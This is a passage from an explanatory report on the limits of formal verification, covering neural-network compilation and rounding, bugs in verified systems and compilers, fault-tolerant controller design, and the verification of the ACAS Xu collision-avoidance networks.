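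Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, derive the tolerance from what the network is for. Let f(x) be the true answer for input x, f₁(x) the trained network's answer and f₂(x) the chip's answer. Then

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|.

One of their networks estimates the weight of a helicopter. Its largest error was 0.55 and the designers allowed 1.0, which left 0.44 for the chip. Seven other measures of accuracy gave their own limits, the strictest of which was 0.008. They then compared several number formats with the trained network:

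| Number format | Largest difference from the trained network | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version also ran on an embedded processor, where the largest difference was the same, while the less precise versions ran only on a server. Valot and colleagues call the result "semantics preservation," but they measured the differences on 4,288 test samples rather than proving a theorem like CompCert's, so another input could produce a larger difference. They leave a proof of the limit to future work. The draft European guidance they follow covers only systems whose failure would have less serious consequences.

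Rounding also undermines some proofs about networks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that network verifiers prove limits on the output of an ideal network that never rounds. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behavior accordingly. A network could do this with the three-number sum by multiplying the resulting 1 or 0 by a large weight and using it as a switch. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

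### Bugs in deep-learning compilers

Ordinary bugs are common as well. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examines 296 problems that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over one year. In 57 of them (19 percent), the compiler silently produced a network with wrong outputs. One of these bugs kept the language model OLMo from training properly.

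Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The largest group, about a fifth, involved data that one part of a program changes in place while another part refers to it by a different name. If the compiler loses track of the fact that both names refer to the same data, the other part keeps using old values. Five existing testing tools together could find only 34 percent of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark. The researchers' own tool found 23 new bugs, all of which the developers confirmed.

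Other studies found similar numbers. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 new bugs, 40 in the compiler TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime, which runs ONNX files. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) analyzes 123 known bugs in the parts of compilers that read in a network, and reports 23 new ones, 15 of them confirmed. Feng and colleagues found 25 bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, 24 of them within a month. Fifteen were crashes, which leave no faulty program behind, and the other ten silently gave wrong results.

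These counts depend on how hard people looked, so they don't measure how often a compiled network fails. They probably leave out many subtle errors, because testers ignore differences within a chosen tolerance. Feng and colleagues counted a result as wrong only if it was off by more than 0.001 and by more than 1 percent, so the image that flips the press's decision would have passed their test.

Developers had confirmed 42 of the bugs in the 2025 study, and 33 of those were in optimizations. Optimizations are also the part of a C compiler where CompCert's proofs made the clearest difference.

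### Proofs for compiled networks

Nobody has yet built a compiler for neural networks that is verified the way CompCert is, but there are proofs for parts of the compilation process. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) covers the last step, in which the compiler replaces part of the network with a few commands that configure and start an accelerator, a chip with built-in circuits for large operations such as multiplying matrices. Most compilers do not verify that these commands do what the original code did.

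Bolt uses a formal description of the hardware to prove that a piece of software and an accelerator chip's version of the same computation are equivalent. This is difficult because the chip splits the work into many nested loops and rearranges the data in its memory. A person first rewrites the software so that its loops match the chip's, then describes where each piece of data ends up, and an automatic solver completes the proof. The hardest example, one layer of a network on an open-source speech-recognition chip, had 29 loops nested up to seven deep. The solver needs fixed data sizes, so a layer of a different size needs a new run. Bolt is a research prototype and has been tested on two accelerators.

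With *TorchLean* (2026), users define a network in the proof assistant Lean and use the same definition to run it and to prove things about it, so nothing can get lost in an export between the two. The definition also includes the rounding of 32-bit numbers. There is still no proof that TorchLean's compiler is correct for every network.

Aircraft makers are trying the more conventional route of turning the network into plain C. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) calls for generated code that a person can trace back to the exported network. ACETONE, a code generator from Airbus, ONERA and the University of Toulouse, produces C code intended for certification. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extend it to multi-core processors and analyze the longest time the network can take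 to run.

C code generated from a neural network fixes the order of every addition, and CompCert's proof has covered floating-point arithmetic since 2012. An engineer who compiled this code with CompCert would not need to allow for numerical differences between the C code and the assembly code. The engineer would need a tolerance only for the steps from the training framework to C, which remain unproved. The network would run slowly, but that may be acceptable for a small one.

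### A faithful compiler and a correct network

If the press's network fails to recognize a hand in a gray glove, a binary produced by a perfect compiler would fail to recognize it too. Proving that a compiler preserves a network's behavior is a hard but well-defined problem. Such a proof does not show whether that behavior is correct, and a better compiler does not help with that.

Leroy's implication, S ⊨ Spec ⇒ T ⊨ Spec, applies only to a property that somebody has established for the source. Nobody can do that for the press's camera without a definition of "hand" in terms of pixels. Valot and colleagues use accuracy on test samples instead. Their method can show that the chip is about as accurate as the trained network on those samples, including any the network gets wrong.

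## Errors in specifications and physical damage

Even if a chain of proofs connects the requirements to the binary, the machine can still do the wrong thing. The specification may be wrong, or the proof may rest on a false assumption. The hardware may also stop behaving as the model describes, for example after a fire.

### Bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence about wrong specifications and assumptions comes from outside the weapons laboratories. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The researchers read the code, ran it with unreliable networks and disks, and checked whether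 bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network communication | 5 | The server assumed that one read from the network returns a client's whole request |
| Disk storage | 3 | The server erased the old copy of its data before it had safely written the new one |
| Resource limits | 3 | The server tried to send packets larger than the network allows |
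| Specification | 2 | The specification left out a property that many users would expect |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the 11 bugs in communication, storage and resource limits to the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Nine of them made servers crash or hang. One occurred in code that a tool had generated from a proved function. The function called itself once for every entry a lagging server had missed, and it ran out of memory after more than 500,000 missed requests. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

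None of the 16 bugs the researchers found in more than eight months of searching was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other. Over one year, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, protocols are hard to get right, so the absence of protocol bugs is decent evidence that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had no shim bugs.

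Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to make unproved code violate its requirements, but proved code violates them only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides the programmer's.

### Proving the wrong property

IronFleet's specification is the clearest example of one that guaranteed something other than what users would expect. A network can deliver a request twice, and a client that gets no answer may send its request again. If the request is "add one to the counter", the server has to recognize the duplicate. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program.

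The developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include it, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Whether or not this counts as a bug, a later programmer could have accidentally broken the duplicate check, and the proof would still have passed.

The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo, so the program was meant to check that the photo isn't empty. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, which could never fail because the program had just confirmed that the post said "Uploaded".

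One of IronFleet's tools could report that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted something false. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. The prover did crash in practice, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

### A dispute over verified cryptography

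A newer case concerns Cryspen, which sells partly verified cryptographic libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that the company's verification had missed. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The count had risen to 16 across six projects by April, according to *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026). The 16 included mistakes in unproved wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, which are false statements that a proof takes for granted.

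Cryspen replied in February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code so far. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes this statement and disputes it. The disagreement seems to be partly about what to call a bug in verified code. If a program meets a wrong specification, its proof is valid but the program is still wrong, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that qualifies. These counts come from one critic, since Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which is in open conflict with Cryspen.

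Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* gives a less contentious account of an older project. It acknowledges several bugs in nine years of using HACL\*, a cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code.

Cryspen's tool Hax translates Rust programs into F\*, a language for proofs, and the proofs are about the translated version. Kobeissi (2026) also argues in *Verification Facade* that this translation distorts some details that matter for security. Sandia faces the same kind of risk wherever an unproved tool translates a diagram or program before the proof begins.

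### Checking a specification

Armstrong and Hulette warn that informal specifications can hide mistakes, which programmers then copy into the implementation. Formal specifications can contain mistakes too. According to Morris Wright and colleagues, it is hard to write a specification for a system as complex as a nuclear weapon without deadlocks or race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events. In 2023, they wrote that research was still needed on methods for showing that such a specification is self-consistent.

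Engineers can simulate a specification before they prove anything about it, but a simulation covers only what they think to try. In a simulation of the first press design, someone who tapped one button and let go would have run into one of the eight missing cases.

A vacuity check looks for properties that hold trivially. The press property "drive → G" (whenever the ram drives, the guard reads closed) is true of a press that never drives. An engineer can rule this out by using the model checker to find a run in which the ram drives. The engineer can also replace G with "false" and repeat the proof, which should now fail. If it still succeeds, the original property holds regardless of what the guard reads.

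Negative testing means putting a mistake into the program to see whether the proof fails. If an engineer deletes the guard from the rule for driving the ram, a proof of "drive → G" must fail. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. It needed an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function it changed, to produce a version of IronFleet that passed verification without the check for duplicates. Mayo and colleagues describe a Sandia trial that used deliberate violations for a similar purpose.

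Describing the system twice also helps. In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (1998), Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues compare a description of how the system operates with a separate list of properties it should have, and report any contradictions. The two descriptions are more likely to contain different mistakes if different people write them. Fonseca and colleagues similarly recommend that tests of a specification come from people who did not write it. They tested IronFleet's specification by combining it with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. This confirmed that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicates.

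The model also needs checking. Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues (2012) point out in *Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties* that engineers often build the model separately from the implementation, so it can be inaccurate or incomplete. Their remedy is equivalence checking, in which a tool compares the model with the design.

The most ambitious defense is to prove that the specification is complete. Evans describes this as one of two aims of his project at Sandia. The other is to prove that the implementation obeys the specification in every possible execution. But a complete specification can still be wrong, a limitation that also applies to Punnoose's check for gaps in chip assertions. The repaired press controller has a next mode and an output for every input, but it still breaks the OSHA rule about interrupted strokes.

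### When a circuit stops being digital

Proofs about digital logic treat every signal as 0 or 1. In a real circuit, 0 and 1 are voltages, such as 0 and 5 volts, and a signal can also have a voltage between them. *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* (Mayo, 2017) describes how Sandia researchers have tried to include these intermediate voltages in their proofs.

Even without damage, no physical device can guarantee a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity within a fixed time, a result known as Buridan's Principle. If the voltage from the press's guard sensor is right at the threshold when the controller reads it, the result may stay undecided for a while. Designers of clocked circuits can mostly ignore this problem inside the circuit, but not where it receives signals from outside.

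Mayo's example is a thermostat that adds a pulse of heat H at regular intervals if the temperature is below a threshold T\*. Within a margin ε of the threshold, it may deliver any fraction of the pulse. All temperatures are relative to the surroundings, and between pulses the temperature falls by a factor of e^α. Mayo's team proved in Coq that a temperature that starts between two positive limits A and B stays between them if

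A ≤ min(H / (e^α − 1), (T\* − ε) / e^α) and B ≥ T\* + ε + H.

Suppose each pulse adds 10 degrees, the threshold is 12, the margin is 1 and the object loses half its extra heat between pulses. The temperature then stays between 5.5 and 23 degrees. The indecision is harmless here because a full pulse, a partial pulse and no pulse are all acceptable near the threshold.

Radiation, heat or impact can severely disturb a circuit. Digital simulators can't represent the electrical effects, and simulating a whole chip electrically takes too much computation. *Digital/Analog Cosimulation using CocoTB and Xyce* (Smith, Mayo and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype that combines the two methods. It simulates the circuit digitally and switches to an electrical model only for the affected part, while the disturbance lasts.

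The researchers tried this on the controller of an open-source encryption circuit, using an electrical model for one flip-flop, a component that stores one bit. The digital simulation gives only a 0 or a 1, but the electrical model needs a starting voltage at every internal point. In 100 simulations with random inputs, the internal voltages fell into two clear patterns, one for each output value, so the researchers could start from the pattern that matched the digital output. They then applied a photocurrent, an unwanted current that radiation can cause, just as an input switched off. The switch should have reset the controller, but the controller briefly signaled that it had finished. The researchers call this a proof of concept. It covered one disturbance in one component, and they set up most of it by hand.

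### Adding damage to the press

A simulation like this gives engineers a digital trace of the damage, such as a list of flipped bits. They can add the flip to the formal model as an extra transition and try to prove safety again. Let T stand for the controller's normal rules, and let F describe a tick in which the controller follows its rules but one bit of the new mode comes out wrong. The induction step for an invariant Inv becomes

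Inv ∧ (T ∨ F) ⇒ Inv′.

Suppose the press stores its mode in two bits, with Idle as 00, Wait as 01, Press as 10 and Fault as 11. There are eight possible single flips:

| Correct mode | If the first bit flips | If the second bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (00) | Press | Wait |
| Wait (01) | Fault | Idle |
| Press (10) | Idle | Fault |
| Fault (11) | Wait | Press |

The requirement that the press must not drive after a fault until the operator has released both buttons now fails. Suppose the controller is in Fault, the guard is closed and the operator is still holding both buttons. If the second bit flips, the mode becomes Press and the ram drives. If the first bit flips, the mode becomes Wait, then changes to Press one tick later because the buttons are still held. The other six flips can't violate this requirement, though the flip from Idle to Press drives the ram for a tick with nobody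 touching the buttons. The counter also has two bits, but a flip there only changes how long the controller stays in Wait.

Rearranging the codes doesn't help. In any two-bit code, Fault is one bit flip away from two of the other three modes, and each of those modes lets an operator who is holding both buttons start the ram.

The guard requirement, "drive → G", still holds under all eight flips, because it follows from the definition of "drive" whatever the mode is. Mayo points out that existing proofs can reveal this kind of robustness without further work. If a proof doesn't depend on some part of the system, the property also holds when that part malfunctions.

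### One bit per mode

A safer design uses four bits, one for each mode. Idle is 0001, Wait is 0010, Press is 0100 and Fault is 1000. Flipping any one bit in one of these words produces a word with either no 1s or two. No such word stands for a mode, so the designer can add a rule that sends every invalid word to Fault.

The release requirement now has a short proof. The invariant is that after a fault, the stored word differs from 1000 in at most one bit until the operator has released both buttons. This holds because the normal rules and the new rule both write 1000 while the operator holds a button, and a flip changes at most one bit of that word. The word for Press differs from 1000 in two bits, so the ram can't drive.

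The proof allows a bit flip at every tick, because the controller rewrites the word each time. It therefore also covers a memory cell permanently stuck at 0 or 1. A press with a stuck cell may never work again, so this design gives the "never" requirement priority over the "always" requirement.

The design could still fail in two ways. The rule for driving the ram has to compare all four bits with 0100. If it checked only the Press bit, a flip from 1000 to 1100 would drive the ram for one tick before the controller corrected the word. A design tool might also remove the rule for invalid words as unnecessary, because those words never occur in undamaged hardware.

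If two bits flip in the same tick, the proof no longer applies. A double flip can turn 1000 into 0100, the valid code for Press, and the ram drives. Other double flips can turn 1000 into Wait or Idle, and in both cases the held buttons start the ram one tick later. In total, three of the 24 possible double flips break the rule. A five-bit code such as 00000, 00111, 11001 and 11110 would detect every double flip, because any two of these words differ in at least three places, but a triple flip could go undetected.

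The proof holds only for the fault model, the list of failures that the engineer chose to include. Safety then depends on how likely damage outside that list is. Suppose each bit independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping during a tick in which the press is in Fault with both buttons held and the guard closed. With two bits, the chance of an unsafe mode is about 2 in 1,000. With four bits, it is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million.

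The second figure assumes that errors are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for separately written programs. A fire is unlikely to damage exactly one bit. The code also protects only the stored mode. Mayo makes the same point about error-correcting memory, which repairs stored data but does not protect the calculations on it.

### Fail-safe behavior as an abstraction

Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2016), in *Leveraging Abstraction to Establish Out-of-Nominal Safety Properties*, suggest designing for damage from the start. Engineers call a system's behavior out-of-nominal when damage breaks the assumptions of its normal logic. A broken logic gate might give any output, and a broken sensor might give random readings. If the model of the damaged system allows these faults as well as normal behavior, the undamaged system is a refinement of that model. Any "never" requirement that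 holds for the model then also holds for the undamaged system.

The designer can therefore start with an abstract model that includes the failures and only the most critical requirements, then add the normal behavior by refinement. For the press, the abstract model might let the mode change arbitrarily at every tick, with "drive → G" as the only requirement. Later models would restrict how the mode changes and add the requirement about releasing the buttons.

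Mayo and colleagues demonstrated this on a turnstile with three true-or-false variables, for the lock, the coin and the push. They wrote a normal model and an out-of-nominal model in TLA+, which Sandia also used for the waveform generator. A model checker confirmed that each model met its own safety requirements and that the normal model refined the out-of-nominal one.

The method assumes that the requirements for a damaged system are a weaker version of the normal ones. This is often reasonable, because people accept that a damaged machine may stop working as long as it does nothing catastrophic. But the assumption excludes requirements that apply only after damage, such as a rule that an overheated press must lock itself permanently. Someone also has to use physical models to show that the abstract failures in the proof cover real damage. Otherwise the proof may miss failures that actually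 happen.

### Damage that nobody modeled

Mayo also hypothesizes, more speculatively, that designs constrained by formal methods are more robust even against unforeseen failures. The idea comes from networks of simple logic gates, where an error tends to die out if each gate has few inputs but tends to spread if the network is more densely connected.

Armstrong and colleagues show two randomly generated networks of this kind that add a pair of one-bit numbers. Both add correctly when there are no errors. With errors in 1 percent of bits, the network with an average of 1.5 inputs per gate got 0.10 output bits wrong on average, and the one with 2.5 inputs got 0.73 wrong. Mayo and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to run a similar comparison on the turnstile's safety-critical logic. The sparse network tolerated any single bit flip in its first 15 layers of logic, while a single flip in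 the first layer could corrupt the dense one.

These results show that a circuit's structure affects how errors spread, but not that formal methods lead engineers to the better structure, because the researchers selected the networks from random samples. In a 2019 talk, Armstrong and colleagues cited the low number of bugs in CompCert as further support, but that is evidence about programming mistakes, not physical damage.

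All the published out-of-nominal work is research on turnstiles, adders and an open-source encryption circuit. In a 2016 poster, Armstrong and colleagues present fail-safe design by abstraction as a method for nuclear weapon controls, but no public document names a weapon component that Sandia has verified this way.

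## The ACAS Xu networks and the limits of proof about a neural network

The proofs discussed so far have been about logic that people wrote. The most studied attempt to prove properties of a learned component concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is a favorable case because the networks are small and a table already lists the intended answer for millions of situations.

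### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to an aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Every second it selects one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers used a model of how aircraft move to calculate the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation, and stored the results in a table.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that the table covered 120 million situations and still took up over 2 gigabytes after the designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version that would run on old ones, which limited it to about 120 megabytes. A neural network trained to imitate the table needed 2.4 megabytes but was 50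 times slower than looking up the answer in the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks and ran only one at a time. Each handled one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

The networks that researchers usually verify have five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The inputs feed six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, followed by five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,300 weights and biases.

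These networks are an early prototype. The operational system uses certified tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented the first method that could prove properties of networks this large. The method looks for an input that violates a property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

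Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The weighted sums between layers then become linear equations, which can be handled by the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. ReLUs are not linear, so Reluplex lets the two variables temporarily hold values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, then corrects these pairs one at a time.

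Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two ReLUs. With x for the input and y for the output, the equations are

a = x,  b = −x,  A = ReLU(a),  B = ReLU(b),  y = A + B.

In the press, x could be the ram's distance from its target in millimeters, negative if it stopped short, and y the distance it still has to move. Katz and colleagues write that the output always equals the input. By their own equations it is the input without its sign, but the two agree for the inputs they use, which lie between 0 and 1. Suppose Reluplex is looking for an input in this range that gives an output of at least 0.5:

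| Step | x | a | A | b | B | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not A + B |
| Raise A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A is not ReLU(a) |
| Raise a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b is not −x |
| Lower b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

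If Reluplex has tried to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases. The ReLU passes its input through in one case and outputs 0 in the other, so it is linear in both.

Splitting can also prove that no violation exists. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the output must not exceed 1.5. If a is at least 0, then B is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If a is at most 0, then A is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1, so neither case allows a violation.

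Splitting on all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. But each split narrows the possible values of other variables, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

There is no guarantee of this, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof shows that a network can encode any logic puzzle of a standard hard type, 3-SAT. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "u or v or w" becomes

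1 − ReLU(1 − (u + v + w)),

which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. "Not u" is 1 − u. A puzzle consists of n such clauses that must all be true, so the network adds up their values, and the question is whether any input makes the sum equal n. A few extra ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle.

### The ten properties

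Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks. The times in the table leave out the runs that timed out.

| | Property, abridged | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
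| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Holds | 8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 | Holds | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 |
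| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 6 |

The successful runs took about ten days in total. On eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

The two failures had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the developers decided that the networks' behavior was acceptable because the networks are meant to favor repeating the previous advisory, so the failed proof had exposed a mistake in the specification.

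### Bound propagation

Most of today's leading verifiers calculate limits on what the network can output, layer by layer. The simplest version tracks an interval for each value. In the two-ReLU network with x between −1 and 1, both a and b lie between −1 and 1, so A and B lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, because the intervals don't record that a and b are opposites and so allow both to be 1 at once.

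Linear bounds keep track of the connection. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which proves the requirement without any splitting. Such bounds get looser with every layer of a deep network. When they are too loose, the verifier splits a ReLU or the input range into two parts and calculates new bounds for each. This is called branch and bound. The calculations suit graphics processors, which can work on many parts at once.

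### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools for 2026. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out and a later tool had taken 1.7 hours.

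The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its two developers created with the AI programming agent Claude Code in two months. The winner's results on five of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
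| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Classifiers trained for provability | Not given | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but only five inputs, which the problems restrict to small ranges. The problems for image classifiers are also local. The task is to determine whether the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from a particular one by at most a small amount per pixel.

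### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are part of the trusted base, and some make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and the lowest-ranked tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported violations.

Rounding is a more basic problem. Many verifiers ignore the network's rounding and also round in their own calculations. Reluplex measures its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps and restores its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) cites a report that Reluplex sometimes produced false violations. Szász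 and colleagues showed with their specially built networks that rounding can also make a verifier miss real violations.

The competition used to accept violations that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct, one for proving the property and the other for finding an input just outside the permitted range. Since 2026 the input has to meet the limits exactly, and the organizers run the network themselves with a fixed version of the software. A tool that reports a violation whose output misses by up to 0.0001 avoids a penalty, but that violation no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

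Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input that triggers it. A claim that no violation exists is harder to check, because the competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that a separate program could verify. The organizers call this a longer-term goal. Proof assistants such as Coq already produce such proofs.

### Too many inputs to list

The first precondition for exhaustive verification was a state space that a tool can cover. A deployed ACAS Xu network has a finite input space because each of its five inputs is a 32-bit number, but that space contains 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Trying a billion per second would take over 10³¹ years.

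Listing the patterns of active and inactive ReLUs is not much better. The network's 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, but five inputs can't produce most of them. Each layer of 50 ReLUs can divide the five-dimensional input space, or any region of it formed by earlier layers, into at most about 2.4 million regions. Six layers therefore allow at most about 10³⁸ patterns, which is still far too many to list.

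Verifiers analyze whole regions of inputs at once, much as symbolic model checking does with states, and this now works well for ACAS Xu.

Jia and Rinard instead shrink the problem by rounding each input to the nearest value in the table before it enters the network. The network can then receive only 860,672 different inputs, and a single processor core can test them all in under a second. Property 9 involves just 60 of them. If the test runs on the same software as the aircraft, the result is exact and includes any rounding errors. The method works however complicated the network is. Jia and Rinard had to train their own networks because the developers could not release the original training data for regulatory reasons.

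The network can no longer distinguish between inputs that round to the same value, but this is acceptable here because the original table could not distinguish between them either. The method also works only with few inputs. Ten values for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations, but an image with 3,072 pixel values would have about 10⁹²⁵ combinations even if each pixel value were rounded to one of only two levels.

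### Collisions despite the proofs

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a single network. An encounter can last over two minutes, with a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes where the aircraft will be when the next one comes. Bak and Tran asked whether the complete system prevents collisions in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

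They generously assumed that sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory instantly, and the intruder flies straight ahead at a constant speed. They also rounded the state of the encounter (positions, speeds and headings), which made the number of cases finite again.

Their method works backwards from collisions, meaning any state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart:

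1. Divide all possible collisions into groups, about 1.27 million at the coarsest rounding.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, in which case the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are over 60,760 feet apart, where the system first becomes active. In the second case the system allows a collision.

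The search usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

Random testing would have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. In 150 million simulated encounters, no collisions occurred when the aircraft using ACAS Xu was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

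Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies to the original networks only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,100 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss some collisions.

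### What counts as the right advisory

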